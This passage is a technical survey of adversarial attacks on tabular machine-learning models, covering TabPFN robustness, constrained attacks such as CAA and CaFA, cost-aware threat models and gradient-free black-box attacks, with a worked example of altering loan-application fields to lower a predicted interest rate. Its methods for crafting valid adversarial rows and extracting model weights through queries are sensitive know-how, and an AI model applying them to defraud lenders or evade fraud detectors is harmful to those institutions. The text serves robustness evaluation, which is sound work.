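*Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, shows how much a better search can change a comparison between models. The thesis tests TabPFN 2.0 as a binary classifier. Its PGD attack usually takes five steps from each of five random starts, with a step size of 2ε/5, so the five steps together are just enough to cross the allowed region. The success rate counts only rows that the model classified correctly before the attack.

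On five synthetic datasets with five features each, all the models were hard to attack up to ε = 0.5. At larger budgets, FGSM succeeded less often against TabPFN than against logistic regression or a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. PGD had similar success rates against all three. In a comparison with two small neural networks, averaged over all budgets, FGSM succeeded least often against TabPFN, while PGD succeeded most often against it. One of the networks had been trained on PGD examples, but only at ε = 0.1, which may be why it did little better than the ordinary one.

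PGD was unreliable on one synthetic dataset, where its success rate fell at some larger budgets. This also affects the thesis's estimates of the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each row. Scholten finds these by repeatedly halving an interval from 0 to 4, which assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. If PGD fails at the midpoint, the search moves to larger budgets and may miss a smaller one that works, so the estimates are upper bounds. They suggest that TabPFN becomes more vulnerable to PGD as the number of features rises from 5 to 25, whereas the FGSM results show no consistent trend.

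The strongest evidence of a failed search comes from the Wisconsin breast cancer data, with 30 features and 142 test rows. Scholten attacked TabPFN directly, using 20 steps from each of ten starts, and also gave it the altered rows that had fooled the SVM. The published counts allow a comparison of robust accuracy:

| Budget ε | TabPFN's robust accuracy, direct PGD | Upper bound from the SVM's altered rows |
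|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 81% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 15% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 9% |

At ε = 0.5, for example, the direct attack changed 24 of TabPFN's 139 originally correct predictions, leaving 115 of 142 rows correctly classified. But TabPFN misclassified 96 of the 101 altered rows that had fooled the SVM, so at most 46 rows can be robust. Even with full access to TabPFN's gradients, the direct attack missed most of the damaging changes.

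More search effort strengthened the direct attacks on TabPFN. In a separate comparison on the same data, increasing the starts from five to ten helped more consistently than increasing the steps from five to ten. Even the strongest direct attack still did less damage than the adversarial rows computed on the linear models. Scholten concludes that the direct attacks are weaker because TabPFN's gradients obstruct them, not because the model is robust.

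The pattern also appeared on Spambase, a dataset of emails. At ε = 0.25, a direct attack fooled TabPFN on 404 of 1,151 test rows, while changes computed on logistic regression fooled it on about 796. The direct attack was only FGSM, so its many failures are less surprising. On the Ionosphere radar data, the difference was small: the direct attack succeeded on 24 rows and the changes from logistic regression on 30. On the Haberman survival data, the linear models were so hard to attack that at most seven altered rows were produced at any budget, too few for a useful test of TabPFN.

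Scholten used FGSM on these additional datasets because PGD took too long. TabPFN processes its training rows again for every prediction, which makes each gradient slow to compute. In the timing tests that varied the number of features, PGD with five steps and five starts took about 16.5 times as long as FGSM. This difference encourages testers to use weak attacks on TabPFN, for which weak attacks are particularly misleading.

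A similar check for a regression model would take very little effort. A tester could fit a linear regression to the same data and use the signs of its weights to compute two changes to each row, one that should raise the prediction and one that should lower it. The tester would then run the model on both altered rows and keep the larger error. If this increased the error more than PGD on the model itself did, the PGD result would not be credible.

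### Taking the worst result for each row

Different attacks can fail on different rows, so a tester should combine their results row by row. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, made this a common standard. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if none of the four attacks changes its label.

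The five houses in the table below show why averages aren't enough. One attack raises every prediction by 0.14 and another lowers every prediction by 0.14, both within ε = 0.1.

| House | Error, no attack | Error, upward attack | Error, downward attack | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
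| E | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| RMSE | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With a tolerance of 0.25, robust accuracy is 60% under the upward attack alone and 80% under the downward attack alone. The lower figure still overstates the true robust accuracy of 40%, because house C fails only under the upward attack and house D only under the downward one. The comparison should also include the unattacked row, because the downward attack makes the prediction for house E acceptable.

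AutoAttack doesn't transfer directly to regression because some of its attacks use class scores. A regression version could combine PGD that pushes predictions up and down from several random starts, changes computed on a linear model, and a random search. It could also include CW-R's changes, but only those that fit the same budget.

A tester who measures robust accuracy can save time by running each new attack only on the rows where all earlier attacks have failed. This shortcut doesn't work for RMSE, because a later attack may increase the error on a row where an earlier attack has already succeeded.

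## How far do the results depend on what the attacker knows and can change?

FGSM and Carlini-Wagner assume that the attacker can change every feature freely and read the model's gradients. Real attackers can rarely do either. Limiting the changes can only lower the worst possible error, and an attacker who knows less about the model has more trouble finding it. The main experiments on both effects use classifiers rather than regression models.

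### An FGSM step on a loan application

Suppose a linear regression model predicts the interest rate on a loan, and an applicant with a predicted rate of 12% wants a lower one. The applicant runs targeted FGSM with ε = 0.1 on min-max scaled features, so every entry moves by a tenth of its column's range:

| Field | Original | After FGSM | Effect on rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in months (36 or 60) | 60 | 57.6 | −0.4 |
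| Rents / owns home (codes 0 or 1) | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Open accounts | 9 | 12.5 | −0.1 |
| Total accounts | 12 | 6 | −0.1 |
| Credit score | 690 | 715 | −0.8 |
| Monthly salary | $3,000 | $4,000 | −0.3 |
| Other monthly income | $500 | $1,000 | −0.1 |
| Total monthly income | $3,500 | $4,700 | −0.4 |

The predicted rate falls by 2.4 points, to 9.6%, but nobody could submit this application. The lender doesn't offer a term of 57.6 months, and an applicant can't own a tenth of a home or have more open accounts than total accounts. The total income no longer equals the sum of its parts. The credit score comes from a credit bureau, so the applicant can't edit it.

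Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort such rules into four types: which features are fixed, what range each has, whether each is continuous, integer or categorical, and how features relate to each other. Their Lending Club loan data have 19 fixed features and ten relationships between features, seven of them nonlinear.

### Repairing the row

Clipping, the usual repair for images, changes nothing here because every altered value is already within its column's range. Masking sets the change to zero for fixed features such as the credit score. Rounding moves the term back to 60 months and the home-ownership codes back to 1 and 0. A tester should round the 12.5 open accounts towards the original value, because 13 would exceed the budget.

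Relationships between fields need more care, because changing one field affects which values the others can take. If an attack outputs 12.5 open accounts and 6 accounts in total, the nearest valid values on the scaled features are 11 and 11, which lower the rate by 0.07 points. Raising the open accounts to 12 and leaving the total at 12 lowers it by 0.09 points. The valid row nearest to an attack's output is therefore not always the most damaging one, so a tester should apply the rules during the search as well as after it.

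Applying the repairs one after another, and choosing the best valid values each time, shrinks the attack as follows:

| Rules enforced so far | Largest fall in rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Credit score fixed | 1.60 |
| Term of 36 or 60 months | 1.20 |
| Valid home-ownership codes | 1.00 |
| Whole and consistent account numbers | 0.89 |
| Incomes that add up | 0.83 |

In the strongest valid attack, the applicant claims a salary of $4,000, other income of $700 and 12 open accounts. This has about a third of the effect that plain FGSM appeared to have. Most of the difference comes from the credit score and the two categorical fields, which the applicant cannot change at this budget.

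Simonetto and colleagues add the rules to the attack's loss as penalties, each of which is zero when the row obeys the rule. For an equality, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides, and for an "at most" rule, it is the excess over the limit. If several rules must all hold, the attack adds their penalties, and if any one of them is enough, it uses the smallest. For the attacked loan, the penalty is min(|57.6 − 36|, |57.6 − 60|) = 2.4 for the term, 12.5 − 6 = 6.5 for the accounts, and |4,700 − 5,000| = 300 for the incomes. The income penalty would dominate the sum, so a tester should rescale the penalties before adding them. The term's penalty also pulls it towards 60, the nearer option, so a gradient attack that starts at 57.6 is unlikely to try 36.

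Gradient steps on a penalty rarely make two sides of an equation exactly equal. Simonetto and colleagues therefore also overwrite one side with the other after each step, for example by setting total income to salary plus other income. In the loan example, this gives a total of $5,000, which is $300 over the budget. Projecting the total back to $4,700 makes it differ from the sum again, so the attack succeeds only if it also lowers one of the other two fields.

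### Distance or cost?

Even the repaired attack may understate what an applicant can do. Falsely ticking "owns home" would lower the predicted rate by 2 points, more than twice as much as the strongest valid attack at ε = 0.1. This changes both codes by 1, which exceeds the budget, although it takes no more effort than ticking the correct box.

One response is to measure the size of a change by giving more weight to features that experts consider important. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports that LowProFool, Ballet and colleagues' attack on classifiers, does this. The attack therefore mainly changes features that a human reviewer is less likely to check.

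Suppose an appraiser of the example house judges importance exactly as the model does, so the weights are 0.8 for floor area, 0.5 for age and 0.1 for plot size. The change with the smallest weighted length that raises the predicted price by $14,000 is then (0.058, −0.093, 0.467). Most of this change is in plot size, where the appraiser is least likely to notice it, but its ordinary L2 size is 0.48, compared with 0.148 for the smallest L2 change that raises the price by the same amount. Weighting helps an attacker most when the model relies on a feature that experts overlook.

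In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso argue that attacks on tabular data should be limited by what the changes cost the attacker rather than by distance. Their example is a fraud detector that sees a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201 is "imperceptible", and the question makes even less sense for a change from an Android phone to an iPhone, but one can ask what either change costs the fraudster.

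They therefore replace the distance limit with a budget in money or effort. Costs can differ between categories, and between raising and lowering the same feature. They can also add up across features, so that falsifying five documents costs more than falsifying one, a difference that an L∞ limit does not capture. A second version of their threat model also counts the attacker's gain. The attacker goes ahead only if the attack's utility, which is the gain minus the cost, exceeds a chosen margin. A fraudster can afford to spend more to get a $2,000 transaction past the detector than a $200 one.

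Kireev and colleagues study binary classifiers, but comparing the attacker's gain with the cost of the attack suits regression at least as well, because the gain grows with the shift in the prediction. On a $20,000 loan over 60 months, cutting the rate from 12% to 11.17% saves about $500. The attack is worthwhile if forging the supporting documents costs $100, but not if it costs $600. A tolerance in percentage points would not distinguish these cases, because the rate falls by 0.83 points in both.

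A defender may not know the attacker's costs, but Kireev and colleagues argue that estimating them takes the same kind of domain knowledge as choosing a distance limit, and that a lower bound is enough. A model that resists attackers who can forge a payslip for $50 also resists those who would have to pay $200. Overestimating the costs is dangerous because it would make the model seem safer than it is.

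They also drop the usual requirement that the correct label stay the same, because any feasible change that gets the attacker the desired result is a threat. In regression, this works better for testing how far an applicant can move a rate than for testing error, because error depends on whether the true value also changes when the row does.

### Learning the rules from data

Someone has to write down a table's rules before an attack can respect them. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work for attacks on neural-network classifiers. Developers still specify each feature's type and permitted values, but a database algorithm finds the relationships between features.

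The algorithm looks for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. In the loan data, for example, two loans with the same amount, rate and term can't have different monthly instalments. An attacked row that matches a real loan on the first three fields but not on the instalment must therefore be invalid. The algorithm tolerates a few violations among the real rows, so a single typing error doesn't remove a useful rule.

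The attack then has two stages. TabPGD, a version of PGD for mixed feature types, searches for a row that the classifier mislabels and whose values are each valid on their own. It limits how many features change and how much each one changes relative to its spread. A constraint solver then adjusts the row to satisfy the mined relationships, keeping it misclassified if possible.

Mined rules may accept rows that could never exist or reject unusual but genuine ones. For example, a rule that no rich applicant rents would fit many small datasets but wrongly exclude some real attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure both kinds of error and find that denial constraints balance them better than an older method, Valiant's algorithm, which accepts only rules without exceptions in the data. In a test on phishing pages, they could also turn more of the rows that satisfied denial constraints into working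 web pages than of the rows from earlier methods.

The TabPGD results also weaken an earlier claim that such rules make models more robust. That claim was based on success rates of at most 60.0% for rows that obeyed Valiant's constraints. TabPGD reached 87.6% with the same type of constraints, so the earlier attack had evidently missed many valid adversarial examples.

### The Constrained Adaptive Attack

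The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines a gradient attack with a search that needs no gradients. It works as follows for each row:

1. Run CAPGD, a version of PGD with penalties for broken rules and a repair after each step. It starts once from the original row and once from a random one, and halves its step size when progress stalls.
2. If CAPGD finds no valid row with the wrong label, run MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects for a wrong label, a small distance and few broken rules.
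3. Count the attack as successful only if the final row has the wrong label, obeys every rule and lies within the budget.

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five neural network architectures for tabular data and four binary classification tasks: phishing links, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and survival in intensive care. The attack could move each row by an L2 distance of at most 0.5. They attacked only rows from the class that matters most in each task, such as loans that borrowers failed to repay, and reported accuracy on that class alone. They counted invalid adversarial rows as correctly classified.

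The table shows this accuracy, in percent, for some of the 20 combinations. CPGD is an earlier gradient attack that also uses penalties.

| Task and network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| ICU survival, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
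| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The loan classifiers would have seemed perfectly robust under realistic rules if tested only with CPGD. LowProFool gave the same false impression, lowering accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in any of the 20 combinations. Many of its changes were probably invalid, because it was designed for continuous features and does not account for relationships between columns.

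Repairing the row after every step mattered most on the loan data, where CAPGD reduced TabNet's accuracy to 6.3% with the repair and 30.4% without it. On the phishing and ICU data, the repair made almost no difference.

With the botnet data, a tester could easily mistake a failed search for protection by the rules. The data must satisfy 360 rules, one of which involves 90 features and requires two sums to be equal. CAPGD, a gradient method, failed on all five networks under these rules. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 rules that limit packets to 1,500 bytes, CAPGD reduced accuracy to 31.4% for TabNet and 0% for VIME. But MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to 0% with all 360 rules in force, so valid attacks existed that the rules had kept CAPGD from finding.

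More search effort had a similar effect. When MOEVA ran for 1,000 generations instead of 100, accuracy on the botnet data dropped from 40.8% to 0.2% for VIME and from 94.0% to 0.0% for RLN, another of the networks. TabTransformer and STG kept about 95% accuracy, which is better evidence of robustness than the original test but doesn't prove it.

CAA also fails the check on larger budgets. On the loan data, TabTransformer's accuracy fell from 23.8% at a budget of 0.25 to 2.2% at a budget of 1, then rose to 7.1% at 5. Simonetto and colleagues note that range limits and relationships can conflict at large budgets, causing the attack to produce invalid rows.

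The standard budget may also rule out changes that are easy in practice. The example code for the benchmark described next scales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and gives each category its own column. If CAA measures distance on this scale, switching from one category to another is a change of length √2 (about 1.41), so a budget of 0.5 would not allow an applicant to select a different category.

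### How invalid rows change the score

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy use CAA to compare more than 200 classifiers. They add a malware dataset with 24,222 features and train the five network designs with and without adversarial examples and artificial rows. They also run attacks that ignore the relationships between features, and count every invalid result as a failure.

In the loan example, plain FGSM lowers the predicted rate by 2.4 points if nobody checks the row, but achieves nothing if the lender rejects invalid applications. An attack that produces only valid applications lowers the rate by 0.83 points. If the original prediction was correct and the tolerance is 0.5 points, the model would fail the first test, pass the second and fail the third. Only the third test measures how robust the model is against an applicant who has to submit a valid form.

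For networks with ordinary training, the benchmark reports these accuracies on the attacked class, in percent:

| Task and network | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack respects the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4 | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| ICU survival, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 74.6 | 45.9 |
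| Botnets, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |

On the loan data, the attack that ignored the rules had no effect, presumably because all its successful rows were invalid. On the phishing data, the same attack made RLN seem far more robust than STG, but RLN was far less robust than STG against valid attacks.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness, but this is true only because they discard invalid rows. If they counted every wrong label, a good search that ignored the rules would make the models look less robust, because it would have more changes to choose from, as in the loan example before any repair. Most of the regression experiments with FGSM count all errors, so they are more likely to overstate the danger from valid inputs, provided the attack is strong.

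Whether to discard invalid rows depends on the system around the model. An online form would reject a term of 57.6 months, but some systems pass sensor readings or database records to a model without checking them, so an impossible row can do damage.

Adversarial training often helped. It raised accuracy under valid attacks from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer on the loan data and from 58.0% to 90.0% for STG on the phishing data, but only from 2.4% to 10.4% for VIME on the loan data. The benchmark describes the malware classifiers as completely robust even without such training, but this conclusion is less certain because attacks on tables with many features need long searches, as the botnet results showed.

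Measuring accuracy on only one class can also make a useless model look good. One version of TabNet, trained with adversarial examples and artificial rows, predicted that every borrower would default. Its accuracy on the attacked class was 100% with and without an attack, but it classified only 20% of all loans correctly.

Accuracy on one class can likewise make an attack look more damaging than it is across all rows. On test loans that borrowers failed to repay, CAA cut TabTransformer's accuracy from 70% to 8%. Those loans are about a fifth of the total, so if CAA changed only them, overall accuracy would fall from 63% to roughly 51%. The 8% matters more to a lender worried about fraud, since reliable borrowers have no reason to make themselves look worse.

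### Attacking without gradients

A bank's customers can't download its model and compute gradients. If the model is a tree ensemble, even the bank can't compute them, because the predictions change in steps. An attacker who can't compute gradients can train a substitute model, estimate the gradient from queries, or use a search method that doesn't need gradients.

To attack through a substitute, the attacker proceeds as follows:

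1. Collect rows that resemble the target model's inputs.
2. Send them to the target and record its predictions. An attacker who can't send queries can use true values from similar public data instead.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce these values.
4. Run FGSM or the Carlini-Wagner attack on the network.
5. Send the altered rows to the target and keep those that work.

FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, so a substitute for the house-price model with weights twice as large as the real ones leads to the same change and raises the price by the full $14,000. If the substitute has the wrong sign for age, the price rises by only $4,000. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops as soon as the substitute reaches the target, so with the doubled weights it would make only half the necessary change and raise the real price by $7,000. Even so, Meng and colleagues' changes transferred to some extent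 between ridge regression and a neural network.

To estimate a gradient, the attacker raises and lowers one feature at a time by a small amount h and divides the difference between the two predictions by 2h. This takes two queries per feature, or 16 for the eight features of the California housing data. FGSM needs one such estimate, but 1,000 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack would need 16,000 queries for a single value of c. On a tree ensemble, h must also be large enough to cross a threshold where the prediction changes. Suppose the prediction jumps by $10,000 when the scaled floor area passes 1.05. For a house at 1.0, the estimated slope is zero with h = 0.01 but not with h = 0.1, which crosses the threshold.

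A query to a regression model reveals more than a query to a classifier that returns only a label. With exact outputs, a black-box attacker can recover all the weights of a linear model with three features in four queries, and then knows as much as a white-box attacker. Rounding the prediction to the nearest $1,000 makes the recovered weights less precise, but the attacker can compensate with larger changes to the inputs or more queries.

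Searching without a gradient works on any model but can take many queries. Kireev and colleagues use a best-first search that changes one feature at a time and continues from the most promising row. MOEVA needs only the model's scores. Its standard settings create 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, so it can query the model about 10,000 times for a single application, which a lender could easily notice.

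Simonetto and colleagues attacked two types of tree-based classifier, random forests and XGBoost, both directly with MOEVA and with rows that CAA had computed on neural networks. The accuracies on the attacked class, in percent, were as follows:

| Task and model | No attack | Direct search | Rows from neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, random forest | 64.3 | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| Loans, XGBoost | 68.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
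| Phishing, random forest | 96.2 | 52.7 | 72.4 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 97.4 | 27.3 | 46.7 |
| ICU survival, XGBoost | 80.4 | 38.0 | 60.7 |
| Botnets, XGBoost | 97.3 | 76.3 | 97.1 |

Lacking gradients therefore doesn't make trees safe. On the loan data, attacks through a substitute did about as much damage to XGBoost as the direct search, and far more damage to the random forest than the direct search did. On the botnet data, attacks through a substitute did almost no damage. The substitute results are also somewhat optimistic for the attacker, because they are for the most damaging of five source networks in each case. An attacker who couldn't test the altered rows on the target wouldn't know which network to use.

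### Foundation models as targets and substitutes

Tabular foundation models reduce the work of building a substitute, because an attacker only has to supply labelled example rows. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests this with TabPFN and TabICL on the loan, phishing and ICU data. Attacks computed on these models transferred to random forests and XGBoost, and less strongly to neural networks. Some of these attacks did more damage than attacks computed on conventional substitutes.

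The foundation models were themselves vulnerable. Under CAA on the loan data, accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFN and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG, the most robust conventional model. These figures again cover only the positive class, here the loans that borrowers failed to repay, so they are not comparable with robust accuracy over all rows.

The attacker in these direct tests knew the weights and the labelled examples. An attacker could realistically know the weights of a public model such as TabPFN, but a bank would normally keep its customers' records secret. Replacing some of the examples with adversarial ones, which requires no retraining, raised accuracy under attack on the loan data to as much as 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for STG with adversarial training.

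### What should carry over to regression

Rules about inputs don't depend on what the model predicts, so masks, rounding, penalties and mined constraints can stay the same for regression. Only the attack's goal has to change. CAPGD could maximise either the error or the prediction's shift in a chosen direction, minus the penalties. MOEVA could select for the same quantity instead of a wrong label. An attack would succeed if the error exceeded the tolerance τ or the prediction shifted by at least t.

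Logic alone also establishes that valid attacks can't do more damage than unrestricted ones in the worst case, and that a failed gradient attack on a tree ensemble is weak evidence that the ensemble is robust. How much rules reduce the damage is an empirical question that the classification results can't answer. When a repair cancels part of an attack on a classifier, the label may flip back, and then the whole attack fails. In a regression model, part of the shift would remain, like the 0.83 points in the loan example. Average error should therefore change more gradually than accuracy as rules are added, though robust accuracy at a fixed tolerance could still change abruptly.

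The regression experiments with FGSM and PGD on ordinary tables have not tested this. Nguyen and Raff, for example, let their attacks change every feature. *TabularBench* covers only binary classification because its search found no suitable public datasets with known relationships between features for other tasks.

A simple first test could use the California housing data. A district can't move, but FGSM with ε = 0.1 on standardised features shifts its latitude by about 0.21 degrees, or 24 kilometres. A tester could fix latitude and longitude, require at least as many rooms as bedrooms, and compare the resulting error with that from an unrestricted attack. Running both attacks on a neural network and feeding the altered rows to XGBoost would also show how well attacks on predicted prices transfer to trees. The published figures for transfer to trees come from classifiers.
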